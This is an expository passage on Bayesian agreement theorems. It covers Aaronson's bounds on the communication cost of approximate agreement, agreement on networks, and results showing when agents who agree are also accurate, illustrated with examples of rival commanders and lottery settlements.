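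Convergence proofs describe what Hanson calls "the mythical end of a conversation where opinions never change", and agents who keep receiving new private information between announcements may never reach that point. Hanson's result holds at any point in the conversation, even if such information arrives, so it gives a more direct test of real disputes. If Alice can repeatedly and correctly predict in public that Bob will remain more optimistic about his own side than she is, the two do not fit the model. They may have different priors, or one of them may not be conditioning correctly or speaking honestly. Hanson thought his result should be easier to test than the convergence theorems, though still far from easy.

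### Which conversations could be rational

An onlooker who has only the transcript can rarely rule out that the speakers are honest Bayesians with a common prior. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of estimates could be the start of an exchange between two such agents. The only restriction is that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because announcing certainty amounts to claiming a proof. An agent who is not certain can be 99.9999% sure of one thing and, on her next turn, 99.9999% sure of the opposite.

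The proof builds a suitable model backwards from the last announcement. Suppose we already have a model in which Bob speaks first and the conversation runs as required from the second announcement on. We can put an opening announcement of 1/4 in front of it by adding two states to each of Alice's cells, one in which her side wins and one in which it loses, with probabilities chosen so that every one of her cells gives exactly 1/4. Her announcement then reveals nothing. For Bob, we put all the new winning states into one new cell and all the new losing states into another. He would be certain in either cell, so his announcing anything other than 0 or 1 rules out every added state. The conversation then continues as in the old model. Repeating the step adds as many announcements as one likes.

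In one of their examples, the announcements are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The two agents agree from the start, but after four announcements they both move to 3/4. So matching estimates don't show that a conversation has finished unless it is common knowledge that they match.

Polemarchakis had already proved a version of this theorem in 2016, for dialogues that end in agreement. He concluded that eventual consensus is the only property a rational dialogue must have. Both papers extend the result to conversations with an expert, whose estimate never changes while the other agent's does. In the transcript 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, for example, the expert might be a good teacher who always announces 3/4, and the other agent a student who announces 1/4 twice before agreeing. The model can also treat silence as repeating one's last estimate, though Polemarchakis warns that if both agents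 are silent, it may be unclear when one round ends and the next begins.

Under these theorems, the person explaining the transcript can choose any prior and any partitions. Someone who knew what Alice and Bob could have seen would have far less freedom, because a given model and true state allow only one sequence of estimates. The construction also needs all of Alice's cells to give exactly the same number, a coincidence that has probability zero under a randomly chosen prior. A long, stubborn exchange of exact estimates between Bayesians is therefore possible but would be remarkable. Such exchanges are much less remarkable if the agents round their estimates, because the cells then need to agree only to within the rounding.

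*Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2021) shows that an infinite transcript can rule out a common prior. In its model, two agents announce their estimates simultaneously at every stage. Agents with a common prior differ only in their information, so an onlooker who hears Alice at some stages and Bob at others should hear a sequence that a single learner could have produced. Suppose that both agents' estimates stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, and that each agent's successive changes add up to a finite total. Then the transcript is consistent with a common prior exactly when the gaps between the two estimates also add up to a finite total.

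So two sequences of estimates can approach the same limit and still be impossible for Bayesians with a common prior. In one example, Alice's estimates fall from 1/2 while Bob's rise from 1/6, and both tend to about 0.307. The gaps between them are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. These gaps shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, which means the estimates converge too slowly for two such Bayesians to have produced them.

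The criterion assumes that everything the agents eventually learn has a positive prior probability. Without that assumption, any two sequences that avoid 0 and 1 are possible, even with a common prior. In practice, the test can never rule out a common prior, because every real transcript is finite, and Di Tillio and colleagues confirm that any finite part of a dialogue is consistent with a common prior. Even with an infinite transcript, the test could not establish that the agents share a prior, because agents with different priors can also produce a transcript that passes.

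### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, S may never run out, so the agents may not reach exact agreement at any finite stage. L. T. Nielsen proved in 1984 that their estimates still converge to the same value with probability 1 if each agent eventually learns the other's estimate from every earlier time.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues extend Nielsen's theorem to a channel that adds noise to every announcement. If the variance of the noise never exceeds ε, the mean squared gap between the agents' final estimates of a quantity X is at most 2√(ε × Var(X)), where Var(X) is the variance of X under the prior. The same bound holds for agents who can guess each other's estimates with a small error. It does not depend on the length of the conversation or the shape of the noise distribution, so small errors do not build up as Alice and Bob keep talking.

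*Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) uses no probabilities and allows any number of states. Its agents exchange messages that depend on what they know, and Crescenzi shows that a suitable class of messages always leads to consensus under three conditions: everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others; anyone who receives a message eventually sends one back; and the dialogue can continue past infinitely many rounds.

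One of Crescenzi's examples shows why the last condition is included. Three people want to identify the true state, which can be any positive integer and is in fact 4. Each may say only "I know that it is k" or "I don't know". They all say they don't know for infinitely many rounds, each of which rules out a little more, and still none of them knows the state. One of them can deduce it only after a second infinite run of rounds, and all three know it two rounds later. The delay arises because the permitted messages convey so little. If all three had disclosed their cells, they would have known the state at once.

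## How many messages approximate agreement takes

The standard protocol ends before Alice and Bob have made as many announcements as their partitions have cells. This bound is weak, because agents with only 100 bits of private information each can have 2¹⁰⁰ cells apiece. If agents want only approximate agreement, however, the number of messages they need does not depend on how much they know. Aaronson (2004), in *How Long Until We Get Along?*, asked whether honest, rational friends might disagree because they would have to exchange nearly everything they knew before their estimates came close, and most conversations are far too short for that. He soon refuted this explanation.

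Alice and Bob approximately agree, or (ε, δ)-agree, after a given message if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ under their common prior. In the reserves example, before anyone speaks, their estimates differ by 0.75 in state 2, 0.6 in state 3, and at most 0.15 in every other state. States 2 and 3 have a combined prior probability of 0.3, so Alice and Bob already (0.2, 0.3)-agree.

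Aaronson announced the main result in *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004) and published the full paper in 2005. For any common prior and any quantity between 0 and 1, the standard protocol brings two agents to (ε, δ)-agreement within 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson considers approximate agreement more fundamental than exact agreement. He thinks the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about the risk of a large rise in sea level and, three times out of four, end up with estimates within 0.25 of each other.

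### Why disagreement runs out

The proof tracks the average of the square of an estimate over all states, weighted by the prior. Let X be the estimate Alice announces and Y be Bob's estimate after he hears it. Bob's new cells partition the set of states in which Alice would have announced a given number x, so his estimates average to x over that set, again weighted by the prior.

Hanson used the same averaging to show that Alice cannot announce which way Bob will disagree with her. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. She should then expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%.

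Since Y averages to x wherever X is x, the average of X × Y equals the average of X². Multiplying out (Y − X)² then gives

average of Y² − average of X² = average of (Y − X)².

If Alice and Bob do not (ε, δ)-agree, the gap between X and Y exceeds ε with probability more than δ, so the right-hand side is more than δε². Bob then announces Y, and the same equation applies to Alice's next estimate. So every message that leaves them in disagreement raises the average square by more than δε². Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, their average square cannot exceed 1, so fewer than 1/(δε²) messages can leave them in disagreement.

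The reserves example shows one step of this. The average square of Alice's first estimate is 0.3 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.43. After she announces it, Bob knows the result on any calm day, and the average square of his estimate is 0.55. The difference, 0.12, equals the average squared gap between her announcement and his new estimate.

The proof can also be pictured as a random walk. While the agents disagree, each announcement moves the next estimate up or down by about ε, in a direction that the speaker cannot predict. A walk with steps of size ε usually takes about 1/ε² steps to reach 0 or 1, where the disagreement has to end.

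The bound can be made four times smaller. If the prior probability of the event is m, the average square starts at m² or more and never exceeds m, so it can rise by at most m(1 − m), which is never more than 1/4. Aaronson mentions this improvement but does not pursue it.

| ε | δ | Messages, at most: 1/(δε²) | Messages, at most: 1/(4δε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 250 |
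| 0.05 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

Halving δ doubles the bound, and halving ε quadruples it. Alice and Bob may not need a small ε, since the disagreement they can tolerate depends on how much they would lose by fighting. The bound is much lower when the prior is close to 0 or 1. If both sides initially give Alice's side a 1% chance, m(1 − m) is 0.0099, and ten messages are enough for ε = δ = 0.1.

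### When to stop talking

The theorem guarantees that the agents will approximately agree after some message, which Aaronson calls "at least a temporary break in the disagreement", but they may disagree again after the next one. Alice cannot simply end the conversation as soon as her estimate is close to Bob's, because her wish to end it gives Bob information that may move his estimate away from hers.

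One solution is for Alice and Bob to choose the number of messages before they start, uniformly at random between 1 and T = 1/(δε²). If δ₁ is the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε after the first message, δ₂ the same probability after the second, and so on, the equation above implies that (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T) × ε² is at most 1. The average of these probabilities, which is the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε when they stop, is therefore at most 1/(Tε²) = δ.

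Lasting agreement can take far longer to reach. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study agents who share a goal and have to settle on an action. Agreement is lasting if the agreed action will never change again, however long the protocol runs. In some of their cases, a few well-chosen bits would be enough for a good decision, but the number of steps to lasting agreement grows in proportion to the number of different observations an agent might have made. An agent with a million possible observations could instead send its whole observation in 20 bits, so two agents who want lasting agreement may do better to tell each other everything they observed.

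### Two bits per message

Exact estimates may have endless digits, so Aaronson also gives a version in which each message is one of three words, which two bits can encode. It uses an imaginary observer, Charlie, who has the common prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Alice and Bob can therefore both work out Charlie's estimate at any point. On her turn, Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn.

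The proof now tracks three average squares, one each for Alice, Bob and Charlie. If Alice and Bob are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from Charlie. If it is Alice, her message of "high" or "low" moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4. If it is Bob, then after Alice's message either he is still far from Charlie and his own message moves Charlie's estimate, or the distance has shrunk because Alice's message moved Bob's or Charlie's estimate. Aaronson calculates that each message from Alice leads to a rise of at least δε²/512 in one of the three averages. None of the averages can exceed 1, so Alice sends at most 1,536/(δε²) messages, and she and Bob together send at most 3,072/(δε²).

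This bound is still independent of how much the agents know, but its constant is large. For ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about 3 million messages, or 6 million bits, so Alice and Bob would do better to disclose everything unless each held more than about 3 million bits (384 kilobytes). Aaronson did not try to make the constant small. Another of his protocols, designed for agents with limited computing power, has them round their estimates and add a little random noise. It needs at most 2/(δε²) messages, which for the same ε and δ is 2,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 24,000 bits.

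### The least that any protocol needs

Exact agreement can require the agents to disclose everything they know. Suppose Alice knows a number x and Bob a number y, each equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and they want to estimate the average of the two. Alice's estimate is the average of x and her best guess at y, while Bob's is the average of y and his best guess at x. These are equal only if Bob's error about x equals Alice's error about y. Whatever they have said so far, x and y remain independent, so the errors are certain to match only if both are zero. Each agent therefore has to learn all n bits of the other's number, which takes 2n bits in total, whereas n bits from Alice would be enough if only Bob needed the answer.

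The same case gives a lower bound for approximate agreement. Alice and Bob are within ε of each other only if their errors differ by at most 2ε. For a given y, this confines x to a window of width 4ε around Bob's guess. If Alice sends t bits, Bob can make at most 2ᵗ different guesses for that y, and the windows around them cover at most a fraction 4ε × 2ᵗ of the possible values of x. To agree with probability 1 − δ, Alice and Bob must therefore each send at least log₂((1 − δ)/(4ε)) bits. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that is 8 bits each.

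So any protocol sometimes needs a number of bits that grows like log(1/ε), while the standard protocol is guaranteed to reach approximate agreement within 2.5 million messages at the same tolerances. In his 2004 talk, Aaronson remarked without proof that about log(1/ε) steps are usually enough for "ordinary" quantities.

### A chain of disagreements

The standard protocol can nevertheless be very slow, because a message that settles one disagreement can cause another. Suppose Alice privately tosses a coin twice and records the results as x₁ and x₂, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Bob does the same and records y₁ and y₂. The quantity they want to estimate is

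0.5 + 0.1 × (x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂).

At first Alice knows x₁ and x₂, but x₁ is the only term of the total she knows. The value of x₂ affects the total only through its products with Bob's results, which to her are equally likely to be +1 or −1. Bob knows none of the terms. Suppose that x₁ = +1, y₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 and y₂ = −1.

| Speaker | Announcement | What it reveals | Listener's new estimate |
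|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | x₁ = +1 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | y₁ = −1 | 0.6 |
| Alice | 0.6 | x₂ = −1 | 0.7 |
| Bob | 0.7 | y₂ = −1 | 0.7 |

After Alice reveals x₁, Bob can compute x₁y₁ but she cannot, and after he reveals y₁, she can compute y₁x₂ but he cannot. Until the last message, the listener's new estimate differs from the announced one by exactly 0.1, whichever way the coins fell.

Aaronson makes the chain much longer and the steps much smaller. Each term is worth 2ε, so the agents remain more than ε apart. The total has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits the length of the chain. But the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so a chain of k terms typically moves only about √k steps from 0.5. Nearly 1/ε² terms therefore fit, if the total is cut off at 0 or 1 in the rare cases where it would pass them. The standard protocol then needs a number of messages that grows at least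 as fast as 1/(ε² log(1/ε)). For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.5, the chain has about 959 coin tosses on each side and takes about 1,900 messages, while the upper bound is 500,000. The constants are far apart, but both numbers grow at almost the same rate as ε shrinks.

This chain is tailored to one value of ε. Aaronson also describes a single chain with gradually shrinking terms, on which agreement is slow for every ε down to a limit set by the chain's length. The number of messages grows like 1/ε raised to a power that can be arbitrarily close to 2. So no proof could improve the standard protocol's 1/ε² bound to a much slower-growing function such as 1/ε.

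*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) uses a similar chain to study agents who exchange probabilities to make a decision. Each round reveals one more term and reduces the average squared error by the square of that term's size. If the terms grow so fast that those still hidden always outweigh those already revealed, the agents may need every round to be sure of the right choice, because they can steadily improve their estimate without knowing which side of one half it will end up on.

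### Letting the conversation fade

The 2005 paper argues that some protocols can do better than the standard one, contrary to what Aaronson conjectured in his talk. It uses what he calls an attenuated protocol, where each successive piece of information is a little less reliable. If the agents break off a chain abruptly, one of them knows a whole term, of size 2ε, that the other does not. If the information fades out over k terms instead, each term should leave a mismatch of only 2ε/k. These mismatches have random signs, so together they should come to about 2ε/√k.

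Alice sends Bob the results of her first k tosses in one message, but with probability i/k she replaces the i-th result with a fresh coin toss. Bob sends her a message of the same kind. Aaronson sets k = 8 ln(2/δ), which is 24 when δ = 0.1, however small ε is. Two 24-bit messages would then be enough in a case where the standard protocol might need thousands of messages.

But the proof has a gap. It computes both final estimates from the true results, even though each agent has only a noisy copy of the other's results. If the noise flips Bob's copy of x₃ but not Alice's copy of y₃, the two agents count the term x₃y₃ with opposite signs. With 24 tosses each, such mismatches affect on average about 8 of the 24 terms of the form xᵢyᵢ, and about as many of the others. The final estimates would typically differ by several times ε, so the argument doesn't show that two such short messages are enough.

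The agents can use fewer messages than the standard protocol does by swapping all their results in two long ones. In the case with ε = 0.001, they would send two messages of 959 bits each instead of 1,900 alternating announcements. Showing that they could also save many bits would require a different argument.

Aaronson left open whether there is any case in which every protocol needs a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε. Twenty years later, the gap between the upper and lower bounds remained. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the theory to many questions and many agents, including people and AI systems, but its best lower bound for two agents and one question is still of order log(1/ε) bits. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes Aaronson's paper as a stand-out in an area that has seen little work.

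Progress has come instead from changing what the agents have to agree on. For instance, if closeness means an average squared gap of at most ε, the equation behind Aaronson's proof directly gives a bound of 1/(4ε) messages. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), agents announce only the action they think best and, with probability 1 − δ, reach approximate agreement within O(1/(εδ)) rounds. This bound doesn't grow with the number of quantities the agents have beliefs about.

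### Agents on a network

When there are more than two agents, some may be able to communicate only through others. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki modelled this in 1990 as a network of one-way links. An agent can send its estimate privately to a neighbour along a link. They proved that all the estimates become equal after finitely many messages if there is a route from every agent to every other and the agents keep using every link.

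Aaronson added a bound on the number of messages. In his protocol, estimates travel from one chosen agent to all the others, then from the others to that agent, and the cycle repeats. Let N be the number of agents and d the diameter of the network, which is the largest number of links on the shortest route from one agent to another. Every pair of agents (ε, δ)-agrees after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

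The factor d² arises because a large disagreement between distant agents can consist of many small ones between neighbours. The outward and inward routes connect any two agents by a path of at most 2d links. If the agents at its ends are typically ε apart, some pair of neighbours on the path is at least ε/(2d) apart. When one of these neighbours hears from the other, the average square rises by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between them, so progress may be slower by a factor of order d².

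The bound therefore depends heavily on the shape of the network. For ten agents, Nd² is 40 if they all exchange messages through one central member, which makes d 2, and 810 if they pass messages one way round a ring, which makes d 9. For larger groups, the bound grows in proportion to N with a central agent and to N³ round a ring.

The guarantee covers each pair separately. To make it likely that all pairs are close at the same time, Aaronson replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by 100 for ten agents. He also expects that a better bound is possible if many agents send messages at once, as they usually would in reality.

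### An average over the shared prior

The probability δ is an average over all the states the agents initially considered possible, so the theorem doesn't limit the length of any particular conversation. Aaronson noted in his talk that it is easy to construct cases where the standard protocol takes a number of steps proportional to n to reach even approximate agreement in some particular state. He also conjectured that in some cases every protocol would need that many bits to bring the agents within ε in every state.

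The proof limits how likely long disputes are. The average squared gaps over a whole conversation sum to at most 1/4, so the expected number of messages that leave the agents more than ε apart is at most 1/(4ε²), or 25 for ε = 0.1. However, the limit on that number in a state with a prior probability of one in a million is 25 million.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed dialogues in which the agents disagree stubbornly for many messages, but the agents must consider such dialogues unlikely beforehand. Suppose the estimates alternate between 3/4 and 1/4. After Alice announces 3/4, the expected value of Bob's next estimate is 3/4, so the probability that it is 1/4 is at most 1/3. The same bound applies when the estimate swings back to 3/4. Before the conversation starts, both agents must therefore give ten such swings in a row a probability of at most 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

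If the prior is false, the theorem gives no guarantee about what will actually happen. Suppose Alice and Bob both assign a probability of 0.01 to the situations in which their estimates stay far apart, but these situations arise half the time. They will calculate a 0.99 probability of agreement, and half of their conversations will still fail. Aaronson considers it difficult to prove anything in this case, because a few states that both agents thought very unlikely might turn out to be common. He interprets the theorem to mean that honest Bayesians with a common prior enter a conversation expecting to agree, and he points out that real adversaries generally do not expect this.

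## Why agents can agree and still be wrong

When the standard protocol ends, the estimates are equal, but each agent may still have much information that the other lacks. One can judge the shared estimate against the pooled estimate, which Alice and Bob would hold if each told the other everything. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call an agent ε-accurate if the average squared distance between its estimate and the pooled estimate is at most ε. They sometimes call the pooled estimate the truth, since neither agent can expect to do better with the available evidence. The pooled estimate can still be far from certain. In a storm, for example, it is 0.5, because neither Alice nor Bob can predict the wind.

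### A fight that turns on surprise

Suppose two armies are fighting over a valley with two roads into it. Alice secretly chooses the road her army will take, and Bob secretly chooses the road his army will guard. Each independently chooses either road with equal probability, and Alice's army wins exactly when they choose different roads.

| Alice takes | Bob guards | Prior probability | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Pooled estimate |
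|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| north | south | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| south | north | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| south | south | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Alice first announces 0.5. She would have announced the same number whichever road she had picked, so Bob learns nothing, and his reply of 0.5 tells her nothing either. Their estimates are now equal and common knowledge, and further announcements cannot change them. Yet if Alice told Bob which road she had picked, he would know who was going to win. The average squared distance between either estimate and the one they would reach by pooling their information is 0.25. This is the largest value possible in any example, because the distance is at most m(1 − m) for an event with prior probability m, and m(1 − m) never exceeds 0.25.

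In the usual example from the literature, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and estimate the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Each gives a probability of 1/2, so they agree immediately, even though their two bits together determine the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this false consensus. Language models that exchanged only probabilities could get stuck in the same way. Bedaywi and colleagues built larger versions, in which the agreed action is worth less the more communication the task requires.

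The example depends on the two roads being exactly equally likely. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each pick the north road with probability 0.51. Alice's estimate is then 0.49 if she has picked north and 0.51 if she has picked south, so her first announcement reveals which road she picked, and Bob knows the result. This is the one-step convergence that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found for almost every prior. But if Alice and Bob round to one decimal place, or don't talk because they know their estimates are within 0.02 of each other, their estimates stay at about 0.5 and are almost as wrong as before.

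### Substitutes and complements

In the fight over the valley, neither pick is worth anything without the other. *Informational Substitutes*, by Chen and Waggoner, proposes general definitions for this kind of dependence. Two pieces of information are complements if each is worth more to someone who already has the other, as with the two picks, and substitutes if each is worth less. If both commanders have read the same scout's report, Alice's copy is worthless to Bob, so the copies are substitutes.

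The result is 1 if Alice's side wins and 0 if it loses, and the error of an estimate is its average squared distance from the result. The value of a piece of information is how much it reduces the error. Frongillo and colleagues compare values within a rectangle, which is the set of states where Alice's cell is in a set S and Bob's cell is in a set T. Whatever Alice and Bob have said so far, the states they have not publicly ruled out form a rectangle, because each message depends only on the speaker's own cell and the earlier messages.

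Within a rectangle, let C be the estimate of Charlie, the observer who knows only S and T. Let A and B be Alice's and Bob's estimates, and Z the pooled estimate. The condition that Frongillo and colleagues call rectangle substitutes is that, for every S and T,

error of B − error of Z ≤ error of C − error of A.

The left side is the value of Alice's information to Bob, and the right side is its value to Charlie. The averaging step in Aaronson's proof turns each difference into an average squared gap, so the condition is equivalent to

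average of (Z − B)² ≤ average of (A − C)².

In the fight over the valley, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.

The reserves example narrowly fails the condition. On a calm day, Alice's knowledge of her reserves is worth about 0.094 to Bob and 0.084 to Charlie, so the two sides' reserves are slight complements. Alice and Bob still reach the pooled estimate after one announcement, so agents can be accurate without satisfying the condition.

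### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement guarantees accuracy under the rectangle substitutes condition. They say Alice and Bob ε-agree if a quarter of the average squared gap between their estimates is at most ε. If the condition holds, any conversation that ends in ε-agreement leaves both of them 10∛ε-accurate, however little they have told each other.

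Their ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the agents' estimates, whereas Aaronson's is the gap itself, which he allows the agents to exceed with probability δ. The difference matters because the theorem's bound depends on the cube root of ε, so ε must be very small for the bound to be useful. If Alice and Bob (0.1, 0.1)-agree in Aaronson's sense, their estimates could be as much as 1 apart a tenth of the time, and ε in the theorem could be as large as 0.027. The theorem then limits the average squared distance from the pooled estimate to 3, but that distance can never exceed 0.25 anyway. The bound is informative only when the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the estimates is below about 0.008.

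| Typical gap between the estimates | ε | Typical distance from the pooled estimate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 |
| 0.00001 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.05 |

The proof imagines Alice telling Bob what she knows in two stages. Let g be the typical gap between their estimates.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N bands, none wider than 2/N. A cut placed at random falls between two estimates with probability equal to the gap between them. One can therefore place the cuts so that Alice's and Bob's estimates are in different bands with probability at most gN.
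2. Suppose Alice tells Bob only which band her estimate is in. It is nearly always the same as his, so he learns little, and the average squared change in his estimate is at most 2gN.
3. Suppose she then tells him everything else. By the substitutes condition, this is worth no more to Bob than to Charlie, who knows only her band. Charlie's estimate is in the same band as hers, so it is worth at most 4/N² to him.
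4. The average squared distance from Bob's original estimate to the pooled one is therefore at most 4/N² + 2gN. Choosing N close to 1/∛g makes this about 6g^(2/3), which is just under 10∛ε.

After a real conversation, one applies the argument to the rectangle that remains and then averages over all the rectangles that might have remained.

Step 3 also leads to a much shorter protocol, in which each agent announces its initial estimate once, rounded to the nearest hundredth. The exchange takes 14 bits. Charlie's estimate is then within 0.01 of Alice's exact one, so under the condition, Bob's typical distance from the pooled estimate is at most 0.01. Agents whose information meets the condition therefore never need a long conversation to become accurate. The theorem is still useful because it covers every conversation that ends in agreement, including those not designed for accuracy.

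Under this condition, agents who ε-agree at some point will also 10∛ε-agree after every later message, because more information cannot make an estimate less accurate on average.

### Why the condition must hold on every rectangle

A weaker condition requires the inequality to hold only for the rectangle containing all the possibilities. Frongillo and colleagues show that this isn't enough, using an example with a coin and two bits. In the valley, suppose both commanders can see whether the day is clear or foggy, with each equally likely. On clear days they pick the same road 90% of the time, 45% for each road, and on foggy days they pick different roads 90% of the time. Both then give Alice's side a 0.1 chance on a clear day and 0.9 in fog. They agree from the start, but the pooled estimate is still 0 or 1.

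Across both kinds of weather, Alice's information is worth 0.16 to an observer who has not seen the weather and 0.09 to Bob, so it passes the weaker test. But once the observer has seen the weather, her information is worth nothing to him and still 0.09 to Bob. The weaker test counts her knowledge of the weather, which Bob already had.

Requiring the inequality on every rectangle rules out many cases. In the published version of the paper, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2023) showed that a randomly chosen information structure satisfies it with positive probability, whatever the number of cells, but their proof gives no useful estimate of that probability. The theorem still gives a useful bound when violations are small. If the condition fails by at most 0.01 on average, however one divides the possibilities into rectangles, the bound on the average squared distance rises by 0.01. On a calm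 day in the reserves example, the violation is about 0.009, so exact agreement would guarantee that each commander's typical distance from the pooled estimate was at most 0.1. In the fight over the valley, the violation is 0.25, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

### Very small probabilities

Suppose Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and Bob puts it at 10⁻². Bob thinks the catastrophe is a hundred million times more likely than Alice does, but the squared difference between their estimates is about 0.0001, the same as between 0.50 and 0.51. Frongillo and colleagues use this case to argue that squared error can miss a strong disagreement.

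Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a forecaster loses on average, under a logarithmic score, by announcing one probability when another is correct. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.17 for announcing 10⁻¹⁰ when the correct probability is 0.01, but about 0.0002 for announcing 0.50 when it is 0.51, although both announcements are off by about 0.01.

Squared error and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences, the family of error measures under which forecasters do best by reporting their expected value. Frongillo and colleagues adapted Aaronson's three-word protocol to this family by having the agents measure their distance from Charlie with the chosen divergence. The number of bits still doesn't depend on how much the agents know. They also proved that agreement implies accuracy for almost every measure in the family if the rectangle condition holds under the same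 measure. For KL divergence, the bound on inaccuracy is of order ∛ε × (log 1/ε)^(2/3).

In a lottery settlement, the difference between two probabilities matters more than their ratio. If the prize is worth 100, raising Alice's chance of winning from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻² transfers an expected value of only about 1 from Bob to her. The ratio would matter if the question were whether the fight might escalate into something neither side would survive.

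### Measuring consensus in bits

Kong and Schoenebeck reached a similar conclusion with a shorter proof based on information theory. They use mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They define agents as being within ε of consensus when an outsider who has heard everything said so far would learn at most ε bits about the result from any one agent's private information alone.

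The standard protocol, in which every agent speaks once per round, provably reaches consensus within 2/ε rounds. Uncertainty about who would win is at most one bit, and whenever a round ends without consensus, the next one reveals more than ε/2 bits on average. With ε = 0.01, consensus takes at most 200 rounds.

Kong and Schoenebeck call private information substitutes if it is independent given the result. Suppose the fight depends entirely on whether a fortress wall will hold, and each commander has a report on the wall from a different engineer. If the engineers' mistakes are unrelated, anyone who knew whether the wall would hold could learn nothing about Bob's report from Alice's. With this structure, the agents' combined information is never worth more than the sum of what each agent's information is worth alone, and this remains true after any conversation. So if each of n agents could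 contribute at most ε more bits, all of them together could contribute at most nε bits.

With two agents and ε = 0.01, at most 0.02 bits remain undisclosed. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the gap between probabilities using the number of bits, then puts each agent's typical distance from the pooled estimate at no more than 0.083. This bound is much tighter than the cube-root one but covers fewer cases. Frongillo and colleagues point out that information of this kind always satisfies their rectangle condition under KL divergence.

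Kong and Schoenebeck call two agents' private information complements if the two pieces are independent before anyone knows the result, as Alice's and Bob's choices of road are. Together, complements give at least as much information about the result as the sum of what each gives alone. Here each choice alone gives 0 bits and the two together give 1, so Alice and Bob meet the definition of consensus before either speaks.

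Complements also give people a reason to withhold information. Kong and Schoenebeck give a new proof of a result about prediction markets, where traders earn money by moving a price closer to the truth. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again, and they may hide information but not lie. Alice does best to reveal everything at once if their information consists of substitutes, because Bob's trade would make hers less valuable, and to wait if it consists of complements. In the fight over the valley, her pick would earn her nothing on the first trade but a full bit's worth after Bob had disclosed his. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* therefore warns against treating traders' actions as honest estimates without first working out what they would gain by holding back.

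### What rivals know about a fight

These results are not about conflict, but we can infer from the definitions what kind of information rivals would have. Some of it concerns facts both sides want to learn, such as whether the wall will hold. Separate reports on such a fact tend to be substitutes, so commanders who agreed after exchanging estimates based on them would be close to the estimate they would reach by pooling the reports.

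Suppose each side also knows its own strength, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the other side's, and the stronger side wins. Alice's estimate of her chances then equals her strength. Her information is worth 1/6 to Bob and 1/12 to Charlie, so the two strengths are complements. But her estimate reveals her strength exactly, so Bob knows who would win as soon as he hears it. Even if both round their estimates to one decimal place, the two numbers identify the winner about nine times in ten. Complements therefore lead to false consensus only if the estimates fail to reveal the information behind them.

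Secret plans are the difficult case. Alice's choice of road does not affect her estimate, and she has good reason not to disclose it, because Bob would then guard that road. If they pooled their information, they would change their plans, and the pooled estimate would no longer apply. When a fight depends on surprise, 0.5 may be the best estimate the rivals can share.

### Whether a lottery needs an accurate estimate

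A lottery settlement can work without a pooled estimate, because each side decides using only its own estimate. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and that fighting would ruin a fifth of it. If Alice estimates her chance of winning the fight at a, fighting is worth 80a to her, so she accepts a draw that she would win with probability q if 100q is at least 80a. If Bob estimates Alice's chance at b, he accepts if 100(1 − q) is at least 80(1 − b). Some value of q satisfies both conditions as long as a is no more than 0.25 above b. In the fight over the valley, each side values the fight at 40 and an even draw at 50, so both accept the draw.

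The even draw is also fair to both sides on average. With a common prior, Alice's side would win half of all fights for which the shared estimate is 0.5, so the draw gives each side the same chance of the prize as fighting would. Someone who knew both picks could see that one side was giving up a certain payoff of 80 for a 50% chance of 100, but neither commander knows both picks.

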